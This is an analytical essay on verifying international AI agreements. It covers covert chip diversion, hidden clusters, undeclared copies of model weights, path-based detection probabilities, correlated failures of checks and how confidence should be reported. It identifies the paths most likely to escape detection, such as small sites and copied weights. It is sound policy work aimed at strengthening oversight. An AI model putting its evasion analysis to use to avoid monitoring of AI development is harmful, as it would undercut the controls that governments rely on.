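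Pessimistic assumptions strengthen a feasibility finding, because a method that works when the parties distrust each other and the hardware performs poorly should also work in better conditions. But this kind of argument gives no estimate of what inspectors would miss. A government could accept all of it and still not know whether the hidden share would be 0.1 percent or 5 percent. The report also notes that its authors do not all agree with every claim in it, so its conclusions should not be read as the result of a vote among experts.

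Scher and Thiergart mostly judge how ready each method is. Chips that report their own location would take time, unlike on-site counts, because manufacturers would have to build new chips or add a second processor. These judgements are easier to check than Plan A's range because an engineer can try to build the device.

The three works are more compatible than their tone suggests. Plan A focuses mostly on tracking chips, as do Scher and Thiergart. Harack and colleagues' finding about data centers could be correct even if a state kept a million chips somewhere else.

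### Would a covert project stay weak?

In the plan's scenario, the pause begins in 2030, about a year before companies would otherwise have built superintelligence. A reader of the plan asked why a covert Chinese project would need over ten years to finish that last year of work. The plan also makes AI research public, so the covert team could read everyone else's discoveries.

AI Futures Project replied that the covert team would have too few chips. In that branch of the story, the team has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the supplement's median, compared with about 100 million used for AI research elsewhere. At that ratio, the covert project would perform as much computation in ten years as the open projects do in 18 days. If it completes a year's worth of progress in a little over ten years, better algorithms or diminishing returns to computation must make up most of the difference.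 The forecast therefore depends at least as much on assumptions about algorithms, which are much harder to count, as on the number of hidden chips.

One of several critics thought researchers would probably discover a learning method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough for superhuman AI. Another calculated that 1.5 million H100-equivalents could match the processing speed of 1.5 million to 6 million human brains, if a brain performs 10^15 operations a second (estimates of that number differ enormously). The group answered that this is why Plan A slows research on algorithms and gets its progress from additional chips, since a covert team can copy ideas but not chips.

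This answer works if officials can slow the development of new ideas. Requiring companies to publish their discoveries was supposed to help, because they would invest less in discoveries they had to share. Dean accepted that most of the slowdown has to come from regulators, according to a podcaster who interviewed him. If regulators failed, a hidden cluster of unchanged size would become more dangerous every year.

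Other readers thought the paper's concerns were excessive. The critic who wanted to destroy chip factories put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent, at least in a world that had gone that far. This critic also believed that most AI chips fail after about five years, which would hurt a project that couldn't buy replacements. Someone else replied that each government gains from secretly going further than the treaty allows, however dangerous both think AI is.

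AI Futures Project considers it very likely that someone would eventually detect a project of that size. In its scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because of lie detectors. In the same discussion, a member of the group put the chance that such lie detectors would exist by then at about two-thirds. The group says the plan does not depend on them, but the governments' confidence in 2040 is higher than the group could justify without assuming that the lie detectors work.

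*Additional research for Plan A* says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, that substantial uncertainty remains, and that further work could improve the analysis a lot. A single published range doesn't show that disagreement. If half the team believed in a range of 0.05 to 0.5 percent and the other half in 0.5 to 3 percent, readers would learn more from seeing both ranges than from any compromise between them.

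### Whether officials would act

In the supplement's range, a diversion is successful if the United States has no unambiguous evidence of it. What happens next depends on how officials respond to ambiguous evidence, such as a shortfall of 12,000 chips that might be due to theft or bad paperwork.

In the discussion of AI Futures Project's plan, the critic who preferred destroying factories told his own story about this. An Indian company describes a new training method too vaguely, and its lenient regulator approves the paper. Academics complain to the responsible American agency, which has 200 employees and is also handling complaints about biased models and an offshore data center that harms fish. By the time the agency contacts India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Months later, tests show signs that the resulting models are becoming less trustworthy,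 and a busy president has to decide whether that is worth a confrontation.

In this story, every fact is available to someone, and the failure is in how people respond. The critic doubted that regulators could slow progress in algorithms by more than a factor of two, but trusted governments much more to control factories and chips, because these are physical objects. On that view, chip tracking is the most credible part of Plan A. The plan's appendix on how the deal might fail includes similar cases, such as regulators who defer to companies and leaders who talk themselves into approving something risky.

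Plan A's main answer is deterrence. Each country would keep much of its newest hardware where the other could destroy it, so a government that openly defected would lose the advantage it was after. This gives leaders a strong reason to stay in the deal, but it helps less with a small, deniable violation, because someone would still have to decide that the evidence justified destroying billions of dollars' worth of equipment. One reader expected cheating to take this form, with a steady series of violations too small to provoke retaliation. That reader also wanted the paper to give measured figures for the plan's security assumptions, including how often people get past a model's safeguards and how much hidden data could travel through monitored channels.

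### How to score the estimates

One outcome cannot show that an 80 percent range was wrong, because the true value should fall outside such ranges one time in five. A forecaster's record over many ranges is more informative. Of 20 independent 80 percent ranges, about 16 should contain the true value. If only ten did, the forecaster would almost certainly be overconfident, since a well-calibrated forecaster would get ten or fewer in about one of every 400 sets of 20.

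Very wide ranges would pass this test while being useless, so forecasters often use a score that also penalizes width. For an 80 percent range from *l* to *u*, it is

score = (*u* − *l*) + 10 × (distance from the range to the true value)

The distance is zero if the true value is inside the range, and lower scores are better. Suppose a trial showed that 2 percent of the chips had escaped. The range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent would score 7.3, which is its width of 1.3 plus 10 times the 0.6 by which it missed. A more cautious range of 0.1 to 3 percent would score 2.9. If the true value were 0.7 percent, the narrower range would score better, with 1.3 against 2.9. The factor of 10 is chosen so that forecasters do best on average by stating the range they really believe.

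Experts' estimates of what a whole system would miss are hard to score because nobody will learn the size of a successful covert project soon enough. Analysts can score forecasts of some inputs, such as chip sales or the number of chips a later audit finds. The 2023 smuggling forecast described earlier shows how far off a careful range can be.

A government could test more by running a trial inspection, in which a team hides known numbers of chips among the country's own companies, with a year to prepare, as Plan A's estimate assumes. Inspectors would have only the records and powers that a treaty would give them, and would state a range for the number of missing chips before learning the answer. If the team hid ten groups of chips and the inspectors found seven, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate would still run from about 35 to 93 percent. Narrowing that interval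 would take dozens of hiding places. Even then, volunteers might hide chips less well than an intelligence service with its country's security at stake.

Existing trials cover less than a whole verification system. Results from Lucid Computing's testbed, which Amodo Design describes, could replace guesses about declared racks but not undeclared ones, because everyone in that test knows where the racks are.

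Organizers could test the officials separately. They could give many teams the same kind of file on a suspicious site, with half of the files based on real violations and the rest having innocent explanations, and record which teams demand an inspection before the deadline. This would measure how often the human part of the system misses violations and how often it raises false alarms. Plan A describes that part in a story but gives no numbers for it.

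## How confidence in separate categories combines

A government with separate detection figures for chips, clusters and weights cannot average them to find how likely it is to catch a violation. This is because a violation is usually a sequence of steps, called a violation path, and the cheater chooses the steps. Some paths require several steps that a verifier could detect, while others avoid the best-monitored category.

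### How the IAEA analyzes paths

For each state, the IAEA works out the plausible ways the state could get material for a bomb and sets objectives for detecting the steps in each. By the end of 2022 it had done this for 133 states, according to the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach*.

*Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, describes a mathematical version of the method. It uses a network whose points are forms of nuclear material and whose lines are ways of getting from one form to the next. A line can stand for diverting declared material, importing material secretly, misusing a declared facility or using a secret one. Software then lists every route that ends in weapons-usable material. If a state has no declared enrichment plant, analysts remove the line for misusing one, but they keep the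 line for secret enrichment in every state's network.

These steps have close counterparts in AI. A state could divert declared chips, smuggle chips in, misuse a declared data center or build a secret one. Copying model weights would have to be added as a new kind of step, because it removes nothing from the declared site.

A path stays hidden only if every step on it does. If the checks on the steps are independent, the chance of missing the whole path is the product of the chances of missing each step. Suppose a verifier has made these estimates for one country over one year:

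| Path | Chance of detecting each step | Chance of detecting the path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden cluster | Diverted chips 60%, secret site 50% | 80% |
| Misuse of a declared cluster | Forbidden work 95% | 95% |
| Undeclared copy of existing weights, run on ordinary hardware | Running the copy 10% | 10% |

For the hidden cluster, the checks on chips miss 40 percent of attempts and the search for sites misses half of those, so 20 percent escape. Together the two catch 80 percent, more than either catches alone, because the cheater has to get past both. Neither applies to someone who runs a copied model on ordinary hardware, nor does the 95 percent figure for declared clusters.

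### An average, a minimum and a list of paths

In the example, someone who copies weights has a 10 percent chance of being caught, and someone who misuses a declared cluster has a 95 percent chance. Averaging the figures would hide this difference. The four figures for individual steps average 54 percent, and the three figures for paths average 62 percent. A government would probably read either average as a slightly better than even chance of catching a cheater, though no cheater in the example faces those odds.

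The average can also rise without any improvement in detection on the weak path. If the verifier added another path with a 95 percent detection rate to its list, the average would rise from 62 to 70 percent, but copying weights would be as easy as before.

Baker and colleagues use the minimum instead. They reason that a party trying to avoid detection will target the easiest of their four subgoals to get around, so the weakest subgoal roughly determines the strength of the whole system. In the example, the minimum is 10 percent, which is the right figure for a cheater who knows the system and cares only about not being caught. It is far too pessimistic for a government worried only about large new training runs, because the relevant paths have detection rates of 80 and 95 percent.

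The verifier has to combine the steps within each path first, then take the minimum across paths. If it took the minimum across individual steps instead, it would rate the hidden cluster at 50 percent, the figure for its weaker check. The minimum also covers only the paths that someone has listed. Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale use from their scheme, so it would omit the copied weights and the minimum would be 80 percent.

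Baker and colleagues also point out that a cheater can combine methods of evasion. Suppose an agreement forbids undeclared work on 10,000 chips, and a state puts 6,000 in a secret site and secretly uses another 6,000 in a declared data center. Neither part reaches the limit, but together they exceed it. They suggest setting lower thresholds for the separate checks, for example half the overall limit. With a threshold of 5,000 chips, each part would count as a violation, although the verifier would have to detect smaller violations.

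A path-by-path report would give all three figures. Unlike the average or the minimum, it could show a government both that the system is fairly good at catching large clusters and that it would probably miss a secret copy of an existing model.

A good result in one category can mislead, as it did in Iraq before 1991. Roberts's *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* describes four prominent cases in which the IAEA appeared to meet its formal goals for timely detection while countries carried on illegal nuclear work. The agency detected violations in only one, North Korea.

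### Figures for undeclared steps

The numbers in the example are invented, and some would be much harder to estimate than others. A verifier could estimate how often its checks catch cheating at a declared cluster by trying to cheat there itself. The probability of detecting a secret site is harder to estimate, and even the IAEA has no figure for it.

Listner and colleagues consider four ways to fill the gap. The simplest assumes that inspectors detect secret facilities as well as they detect violations at declared ones, with a 90 percent chance of detection if they use every available measure and 45 percent if they use half. Nobody can realistically validate those figures. Another counts past successes and failures, which uses real data but has the same weaknesses as the treaty record Baker relied on.

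Another approach divides intelligence work into planning, collecting, processing, analyzing and passing on information, and estimates the chance of an error at each stage. If each stage had an independent 5 percent chance of losing the vital clue, the process would miss about 23 percent of violations. The remaining approach lists signs that a secret activity might produce and uses Bayes' rule to decide when they justify an alarm, which requires an estimate of how likely the activity was before considering the signs.

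The IAEA's targets for undeclared activities seem to measure effort rather than the chance of detection. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno, 2022) reports that the agency's presentations suggest it would base these targets on how often analysts carry out particular studies and, where possible, how often inspectors visit. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sets a target for each step so that the whole path meets a coverage goal, then gives the minimum frequency and intensity of the checks. If a target for a secret step is a number of studies, inspectors can meet it without knowing their chance of finding anything.

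Without detection probabilities, it is also hard to decide where to spend money. *How Much is Enough?*, which applies the mathematics of searching to undeclared nuclear activities, treats the balance of effort among diversion, misuse and undeclared activities as an unresolved problem. An AI verifier would face the same problem in choosing between improving a well-tested check on declared clusters and paying for a search with an unknown success rate.

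### When checks fail together

The 80 percent figure for the hidden cluster assumes that the two checks are independent. Out of 100 hidden clusters, chip records would expose 60, and the site search would find half of the other 40. But if the site search still finds 50 clusters and all of them are among the 60 that chip records would expose, the combined figure falls to 60 percent. The combined figure therefore depends on how many clusters the site search finds among those the chip records miss.

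A single cause can make both checks fail. Suppose the same ministry supplies the shipping records and the electricity data, and there is a 20 percent chance that a cheating state has falsified both. To keep their overall rates of 60 and 50 percent, the checks would have to catch 75 and 62.5 percent of hidden clusters when the data are genuine. Together they would catch about 91 percent when the data are genuine and none when they are false, or 72.5 percent overall. If the chance of falsification were 40 percent, together they would catch 60 percent overall.

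The checks could also do better than 80 percent. If site analysts concentrated on clusters that leave no trace in chip records, such as those built with chips from a secret factory, they would find more of the clusters that the check of chip records misses.

Physical searches often share weaknesses. Koopmanschap and Barten expect independent methods to detect more when combined, but their analysis of data center sizes shows that some methods rely on the same visible signs. A site with the power of 10,000 H100s normally has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A drone would get a sharper picture of them than a satellite, but they would still look ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite image classifier that recognized every data center above 10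 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that.

A cheater who knows that satellites and drones both do badly on small sites can build small ones. Tests on a random mix of large and small sites would then overstate the chance of catching that cheater.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares a combination of methods to Swiss cheese, with the strengths of one method covering the weaknesses of another. This works if the methods have different weaknesses, but a capable state will look for a weakness they all share.

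### Six layers, but how many independent checks?

Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually build six "largely independent" layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could check all four subgoals without the other layers.

| Layer | What it would provide | What could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | A flaw or hidden weakness in the chip |
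| Network taps | Records of data passing between chips | Encrypted traffic, or links without a tap |
| Analog sensors | Power readings and other measurements, combined with replay | Hidden work within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Voluntary reports from staff | A few loyal accomplices |
| Interviews of personnel | Inconsistent answers or accidental disclosures | Staff who can lie convincingly |
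| National intelligence activities | Information from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Good counterintelligence |

If each of six independent layers had a 50 percent chance of exposing a hidden cluster, together they would have a 98 percent chance. But if the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that depend on people, the six layers would amount to two checks, with a 75 percent chance of exposing the cluster.

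Some failures would probably affect several technical layers at once. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that all technical methods need secure software and hardware, often from suppliers that one side does not trust. They also think taps that cover only part of a cluster's traffic might be more useful as a supplement to replay than as an independent guarantee.

The chip layer is only partly a separate check on hidden clusters. Its chips would block forbidden work even at a secret site, but someone would first have to find the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with help from human sources and satellite images.

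The three layers based on people share a more obvious weakness. If a government uses a small group of carefully chosen people and watches them closely, there may be no whistleblower, no one who slips up in an interview and no source for foreign spies. This is difficult when a project needs a large team. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They warn that automation could reduce the number of people needed, which would weaken all three layers at once.

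The argument that the layers reinforce one another is more convincing. To defeat the security features in its chips, a state would need engineers to find a flaw or change the design. Someone with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip company would normally know about such a change, because it requires several approvals. Similarly, a state could hide a data center from satellites by building it underwater, but might have to hire one of the few companies that know how.

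Evading one layer of verification can add a step that another layer could expose. In the worked example, a hidden cluster has a 20 percent chance of escaping detection. If the state also had to recruit specialists to disguise the cluster, and recruiting them carried a 30 percent chance of exposure, the chance of escaping detection would fall to 14 percent.

Baker and colleagues' claim is about a future system. They think the technical layers will probably be possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress, but the three layers based on people could start sooner. If each of those three caught 50 percent of hidden clusters, together they would catch 87.5 percent if they were independent and 50 percent if they failed together.

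The layers offer even less protection against the copied weights. A copy made before monitoring began and run on ordinary hardware would avoid the chip features and the taps. Baker and colleagues doubt that the layers based on people would be reliable, because running a model on a small scale takes few people. Such small use could also fall within the analog sensors' margin of error.

The number of methods in a verification system is a poor guide to its strength. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods, grouped by target: covert projects, declared organizations, declared chips and the spread of AI capabilities. A verifier could use every method for declared chips and still have little chance of finding a covert project.

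### What "nothing found" is worth

If a verifier's search could have found undeclared activities but did not, that result is evidence that there are none. Stephens uses Bayes' rule to examine absent evidence in this way. However, the Washington Institute, a think tank, correctly warns that a report of no findings does not certify that a country is free of undeclared activities.

If *p* is the chance of a violation before the search, *d* is the chance of detecting one, and there are no false alarms, the chance of a violation after finding nothing is

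*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

If 200 of 1,000 countries are cheating, *p* is 20 percent. With an 80 percent detection rate, the verifier catches 160 cheaters and misses 40. It finds nothing in 840 countries, including those 40, so the chance that any one of those 840 is cheating is about 5 percent. With a 10 percent detection rate, as in the earlier example of a secret copy, the chance is still about 18 percent. With a 60 percent detection rate, as for the hidden cluster with fully dependent checks, it is about 9 percent.

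A government usually suspects several paths at once. Suppose it divides its 20 percent suspicion among the three paths in the example, assuming that a country would use only one.

| Path | Chance before the search | Chance after nothing is found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden cluster | 8% | 1.8% |
| Misuse of a declared cluster | 2% | 0.1% |
| Undeclared copy of weights | 10% | 9.9% |
| Any violation | 20% | 11.8% |

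The search has almost ruled out misuse of a declared cluster but has barely changed the estimate for copied weights, which now account for 84 percent of the remaining suspicion. If the government had used the simple average detection rate of 62 percent, it would have put the chance of any violation at about 9 percent and would not have known which path to worry about.

The correct overall detection rate is an average of the rates for each path, weighted by how likely a cheater is to take that path. Here it is 46.5 percent. But those likelihoods depend on what the cheater chooses, and a cheater who learned the detection rates might switch to copying model weights.

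The starting estimate is also hard to justify. Listner and colleagues note that an inspectorate trying not to discriminate would have to use the same estimate for every state, although this would hardly reflect reality. A national government can use its own estimate for each state.

Finding nothing again the next year may add less confidence than it seems to, because a cluster that the first search missed may be well hidden from that kind of search. If the two searches were independent, and the second had an 80 percent chance of detecting a violation, a second clean result would reduce the chance of a violation from about 5 percent to 1 percent. If the second search would miss exactly the same clusters as the first, the chance would stay at about 5 percent.

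Using more checks can produce more false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant countries, independently of the others. If the verifier acts on an alarm from either of the two checks for a hidden cluster, it will wrongly suspect almost 10 percent of compliant countries. With six such checks, it would wrongly suspect 26 percent. If the verifier acted only when both cluster checks raised an alarm, false alarms would fall to 0.25 percent, but it would catch only 30 percent of hidden clusters.

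### Paths that differ in harm

A path's detection rate shows how likely a violation is to escape detection, but the government also needs to know how much harm the violation could do. Suppose a hidden cluster would cause 100 units of harm by training a dangerous new model, and an undeclared copy of an older model would cause 5. With a 20 percent chance of escaping detection, an attempted hidden cluster would cause 20 units of undetected harm on average. The copy would cause 4.5, even though it escapes detection 90 percent of the time.

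The order reverses if a single copy of the existing model could also cause 100 units of harm. Undetected harm from that path would then average 90 units. Someone has to test what the model can do to find out which case applies, because inspectors cannot determine this by counting chips or checking sites.

The benefit to the cheater matters too, because the path with the lowest detection rate is not always the most tempting. Listner and colleagues grade each step for technical difficulty, time and cost, and give easier paths a higher value. They then calculate a state's expected payoff as

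(value of success × chance of escaping) − (penalty × chance of being caught)

Suppose a hidden cluster is worth 10 to a state and a secret copy of weights is worth 1. If the penalty for being caught is also 1, the expected payoffs are 1.2 for the cluster and 0.8 for the copy. The state would do better to build the cluster, even though it is eight times as likely to be caught building the cluster as copying the weights. With a penalty of 5, the cluster's payoff falls to −2 while the copy's is still 0.4, so copying becomes the better choice.

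*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies similar reasoning to AI verification. It assumes that members of an agreement want any cheating to stay secret, so an imperfect system can deter them if detection is likely enough and the penalty is large enough. In the example, the hidden cluster would bring an expected loss if the penalty were above 2.5. For copying weights, the penalty would have to be above 9 because the cheater would so rarely be caught.

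## Should confidence be stated for each category or as one level?

Public statements about verifying AI agreements often give a single overall verdict. In September 2026 David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, argued against relying on Chinese promises to slow AI, saying "We don't have trust and we can't verify," according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* reaches the opposite verdict, arguing that inspectors working inside labs and data centers could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run.

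Sacks was talking about any AI commitment China might make, while AI Frontiers was talking about training runs. The evidence is closer to AI Frontiers' view for a large run in a known data center, but closer to Sacks's for a secret copy of an existing model. Neither verdict is much help to a government that wants to know which promises it could check.

Most of the arguments about how a verifier should word its findings come from arms control, intelligence analysis and climate science.

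### The case for separate statements

Inspectors can give a margin of error for a chip count and an upper limit for leaked data, but about secret copies of weights they can say little more than that they have found no sign of any. It is hard to see what a single rating like "high" would mean if it covered all three.

Among writers on AI, Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, comes closest to making this argument. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns against treating different verification problems as one. A secret cluster is a problem of detection. If a company splits a training run among several firms or countries, inspectors may see every part without knowing that the parts belong together. A third problem is that better algorithms gradually weaken any limit on computation. Daley was classifying problems, not designing a report, but a verifier can be good at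 one of these tasks and bad at another.

A single confidence level can mislead whether it is high or low. If inspectors have an excellent chip count but know almost nothing about copies of models, "high confidence in compliance" overstates the evidence about models, while "low confidence" may lead readers to ignore the chip count.

Some findings also depend on others. Fist and colleagues point out that technical checks can work only if each party is highly confident that the other has no large unreported data centers.

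When one finding depends on another, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, asks its authors to report how certain they are of each one separately (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*). An AI verifier could do the same by writing two sentences. "If the country has no hidden clusters, it has not trained a forbidden model" might deserve high confidence, while "The country has no hidden clusters" might deserve low confidence.

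Separate findings also help governments decide what to promise and where to spend money. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned only the tests they could check from a distance. A government could similarly accept a limit on training while refusing to rely on promises about weights. Suppose one program would raise the detection rate for misuse of declared clusters from 95 to 97 percent, and another at the same price would raise the rate for hidden sites from 50 to 70 percent. For every 100 attempts of each kind, the first would catch two more and the second 20 more. A single overall rating might stay at "moderate" with either program, so it would not show this difference.

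Finally, a single confidence level with a single date can't show that findings go out of date at different speeds. If inspectors have to leave a country for a month, their chip count will probably still be roughly right. But their finding that a model never left its data center lapses on the first day, since someone could copy the model in seconds.

### The case for one level

A government eventually has to decide whether to stay in an agreement. If inspectors give it only six separate findings, they leave the hardest step, combining them, to ministers who know less about the evidence. For example, inspectors can form an opinion about how often chip records and site searches fail together, which a minister can't tell from separate detection rates.

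The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, requires a report with several judgements to have one main message drawn from all of them. It also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce their risk of being wrong. These rules are a good reason to write an overall judgement, but not to leave out the findings behind it, which ODNI also expects analysts to explain.

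Politicians may also quote whichever finding suits them. Daley gives an example from the debate over a complete ban on nuclear tests. A country could weaken a test's seismic signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, but how much this helped a cheater depended on geology, construction and the other traces the test would leave. Opponents of a ban could assume the best conditions for the cheater and treat any remaining chance of hiding a test as a decisive argument against the ban. Opponents of an AI agreement would probably quote a report's entry on undeclared copies of model weights repeatedly.

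False alarms would give people more findings to quote. If each of six findings has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in five years is 79 percent.

However, a single level would not prevent this. Sacks said "we can't verify" without any such table. If a finding states which violation it covers, an official can at least reply that a secret copy of an old model has no bearing on a limit on new training runs. An unexplained "moderate" is much harder to defend. Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to consider giving both the chance of an outcome and the chance of its opposite, because people react worse to a 10 percent chance of dying than to a 90 percent chance of surviving. A verifier could write that its search catches 70 percent of sites above a stated size and misses 30 percent.

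A table can also make guesses look like measurements. A 90 percent detection rate from random sampling looks the same as a 50 percent rate that a panel of experts guessed. The National Intelligence University reports that critics say confidence levels convey "a false sense of precision". Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips could also look more precise than it is, because it depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling investigators discover.

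A one-word confidence level can also hide guesswork. According to the National Intelligence University, American analysts appear to choose "moderate" by default for most of their reports, so a reader can't tell whether the word reflects mixed evidence or habit. Reports would be more informative if they named the kind of evidence beside each number and gave no number where there is no basis for one. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. For the same reason, a verifier who can't estimate a detection rate should write "not assessable" instead of 50 percent.

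### Whether publishing gaps helps violators

An honest report of confidence for each category also shows cheaters where they are least likely to be caught. In the previous section's example, a verifier would catch 80 percent of hidden clusters, 95 percent of misuse at declared clusters and 10 percent of undeclared copies of model weights. A cheater who chose among these at random would escape detection 38 percent of the time. A cheater who had read the figures and cared only about escaping would copy the weights, and would escape 90 percent of the time.

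The real effect would probably be smaller, because a state able to cheat can already see the verifier's cameras and network taps in its own buildings and read public research on how hard it is to detect a copied file. Secrecy is more useful for details, such as which records inspectors will check next or how small a data center must be for satellite analysts to miss it. Publishing a high detection rate can also deter cheating. A state that thought it could easily misuse a declared cluster might decide not to try if it learned that the verifier would catch 95 percent of such attempts.

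As a compromise for sensitive tests, Daley proposes that a panel with security clearances, or one that both sides trust, examine possible ways to cheat. The panel would keep its methods secret but release its conclusions and uncertainty ranges, so that governments could investigate doubts "without publishing an evasion manual".

A verifier could divide its report in a similar way. The public version might give each claim with its kind of evidence, confidence and date. The parties to the agreement would also see the thresholds and detection probabilities for declared sites. Each government would keep its own figures for hidden sites in a classified annex, because those figures depend on spies and satellites.

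This would make less public than Daley wants, because the public version would leave out the uncertainty ranges. There seems little reason to withhold the ranges for declared clusters. For hidden sites, the verifier could publish a broad description such as "tens of thousands of chips", so that the public would know how large the problem might be without learning exactly what size of site is likely to go undetected.

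The public would still have to trust that the unclassified version matches the classified one. One safeguard would be to let the unclassified wording be vaguer than the classified wording but never more favorable, and to have cleared legislators from each country compare the two. Daley acknowledges that no panel can create shared assurance if the parties don't trust it.

### When more certainty makes an agreement harder

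Daley mainly considers what happens when governments try to close the gaps, and imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would not cap computing power, so it would provide only warning. Daley assumes that both countries want this, which may be false if one expects a lead in AI to become permanent.

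To check the declarations, monitors might ask how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even short, routine reports might show how often a lab runs experiments. The other country could store all these reports and use better AI to learn more from them later.

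A country that fears spying will provide less data, which leaves more uncertainty about whether it complies. Critics in the other country can use that uncertainty to demand a stricter standard. Inspectors need more access to meet that standard, which makes the first country more worried about spying. Better analytical software can make the problem worse, because it increases both what monitors can detect and what an inspected country might give away.

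The best reason to prefer a single level may be that a table of gaps would give critics a list of things to demand, and each demand could make the other side less willing to cooperate. But a vague overall rating of "moderate" would not satisfy critics either, and might lead them to demand more access everywhere. With separate findings, negotiators can see whether a particular gap matters to the rule they are checking. They could also weigh how much confidential information each additional check would expose. Replaying 30,000 requests instead of 3,000 might expose little if the data never left the company's building, while a full map of the cluster's connections could expose a lot.

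Daley wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that inspectors learn whether the inspected party is complying, and that party can verify what else the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers it still a conjecture that anyone can achieve this against a hostile government. Daley also wants the remaining uncertainty stated explicitly, so that opponents find it harder to keep changing the standard. That fits well with stating a threshold for each category, although Daley does not propose a report by category.

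### How intelligence agencies and climate scientists do it

A verifier could use an existing vocabulary. ODNI's directive on analytic standards (ICD 203) and the IPCC's guidance both separate likelihood from confidence.

The IPCC needed common rules because its three working groups had used different ones. In the Fourth Assessment Report, one group mostly stated likelihoods, another described the evidence and how much it agreed, and the third combined confidence and likelihood, according to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017). An AI verifier could easily have the same problem, with chip analysts giving percentages and model-weight specialists writing "moderate confidence".

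| | ICD 203 | IPCC guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Likely" | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| "Very likely" | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Basis for confidence | Logic and evidence, including the amount and quality of sources | Evidence and degree of agreement |
| Stating likelihood and confidence | In separate sentences | Usually only one; a likelihood normally implies high confidence |
| Very weak evidence | Explain the gaps and assumptions | If the processes are poorly known, assign no confidence and describe the evidence |

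American intelligence analysts call an event with a 60 percent chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". An international verifier should therefore publish the range of probabilities each of its terms covers, or give the number when it has one.

Under the IPCC's approach, authors choose the most informative kind of statement that their evidence allows, which suits a report on AI because the evidence varies so much. For recorded chips, inspectors might know enough to give a full probability distribution. For hidden chips, experts might give a range and the chance that the true number is outside it. If they knew only that the number was in the tens of thousands, they would give that estimate and a confidence level. For undeclared copies of weights, they might assign no confidence level and describe what they had looked for.

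ICD 203 adds rules that would be useful in an annual report. Analysts must separate evidence from assumptions, explain how their judgements differ from earlier ones and, where appropriate, identify signs that would change their judgements. Under these rules, if confidence in the custody of a model fell because a network tap was offline for two days, the verifier would have to report the change and the reason for it.

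Neither system works smoothly. The National Intelligence University uses two forecasts about imaginary countries to illustrate one difficulty. Analysts can sensibly say that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and that they have moderate confidence in this judgement, but not that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that they have low confidence, because near-certainty requires strong evidence. A verifier should be equally suspicious of a 99 percent detection rate stated with low confidence.

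American agencies have also disagreed about the criteria for each confidence level, and senior readers have found the combinations confusing. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for its judgements and letters for confidence in the sources, but later dropped this. The IPCC has not updated its framework since 2010, according to *Confident, likely, or both*, despite complaints that authors apply it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* adds that readers translate the words used in such scales into widely different numbers.

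Because of these problems, reports should probably give numbers where they exist and a sentence of explanation otherwise. A president probably also shouldn't receive a table of confidence levels without someone to explain it.

### AI proposals that already use categories

Several AI documents already divide verification into parts, but they assess methods, not countries' behavior, because there is no agreement to report on yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes the prospects for verification as fairly good for data centers but much worse for detailed rules about mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe.

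The UN Scientific Advisory Board groups verification methods by type, including software, hardware and whistleblower protection. This grouping is less useful for stating confidence, because one method can provide evidence about several categories. For example, a whistleblower might reveal a hidden cluster or a secret copy of a model.

On November 24 a team including American and Chinese researchers published a study of how to turn the goals of AI governance into "concrete, checkable claims". Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and note that these vary in maturity. Amodo gives an example of a narrow claim, that a company uses certain computing power only for inference, not training. A verifier could give evidence and a confidence level for such a claim much more easily than for "compliance".

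*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) looks for lessons for AI in measuring the intensity of arms control verification. Such a measure, which would score a whole agreement by how much checking it includes, could help negotiators compare treaties. Like a count of methods, though, it would not replace detection rates.

### Separate findings with an overall judgement

A verifier can give its findings for each category first and then an overall judgement with reasons. The judgement should answer a specific question, such as whether a country completed an undeclared training run above 10^27 FLOP last year. To answer it, the verifier would combine only the relevant findings, for each way the country could have carried out the run. Evidence about copies of old models would matter little to this question, but it would be central to whether the country still had a model it had promised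 to delete.

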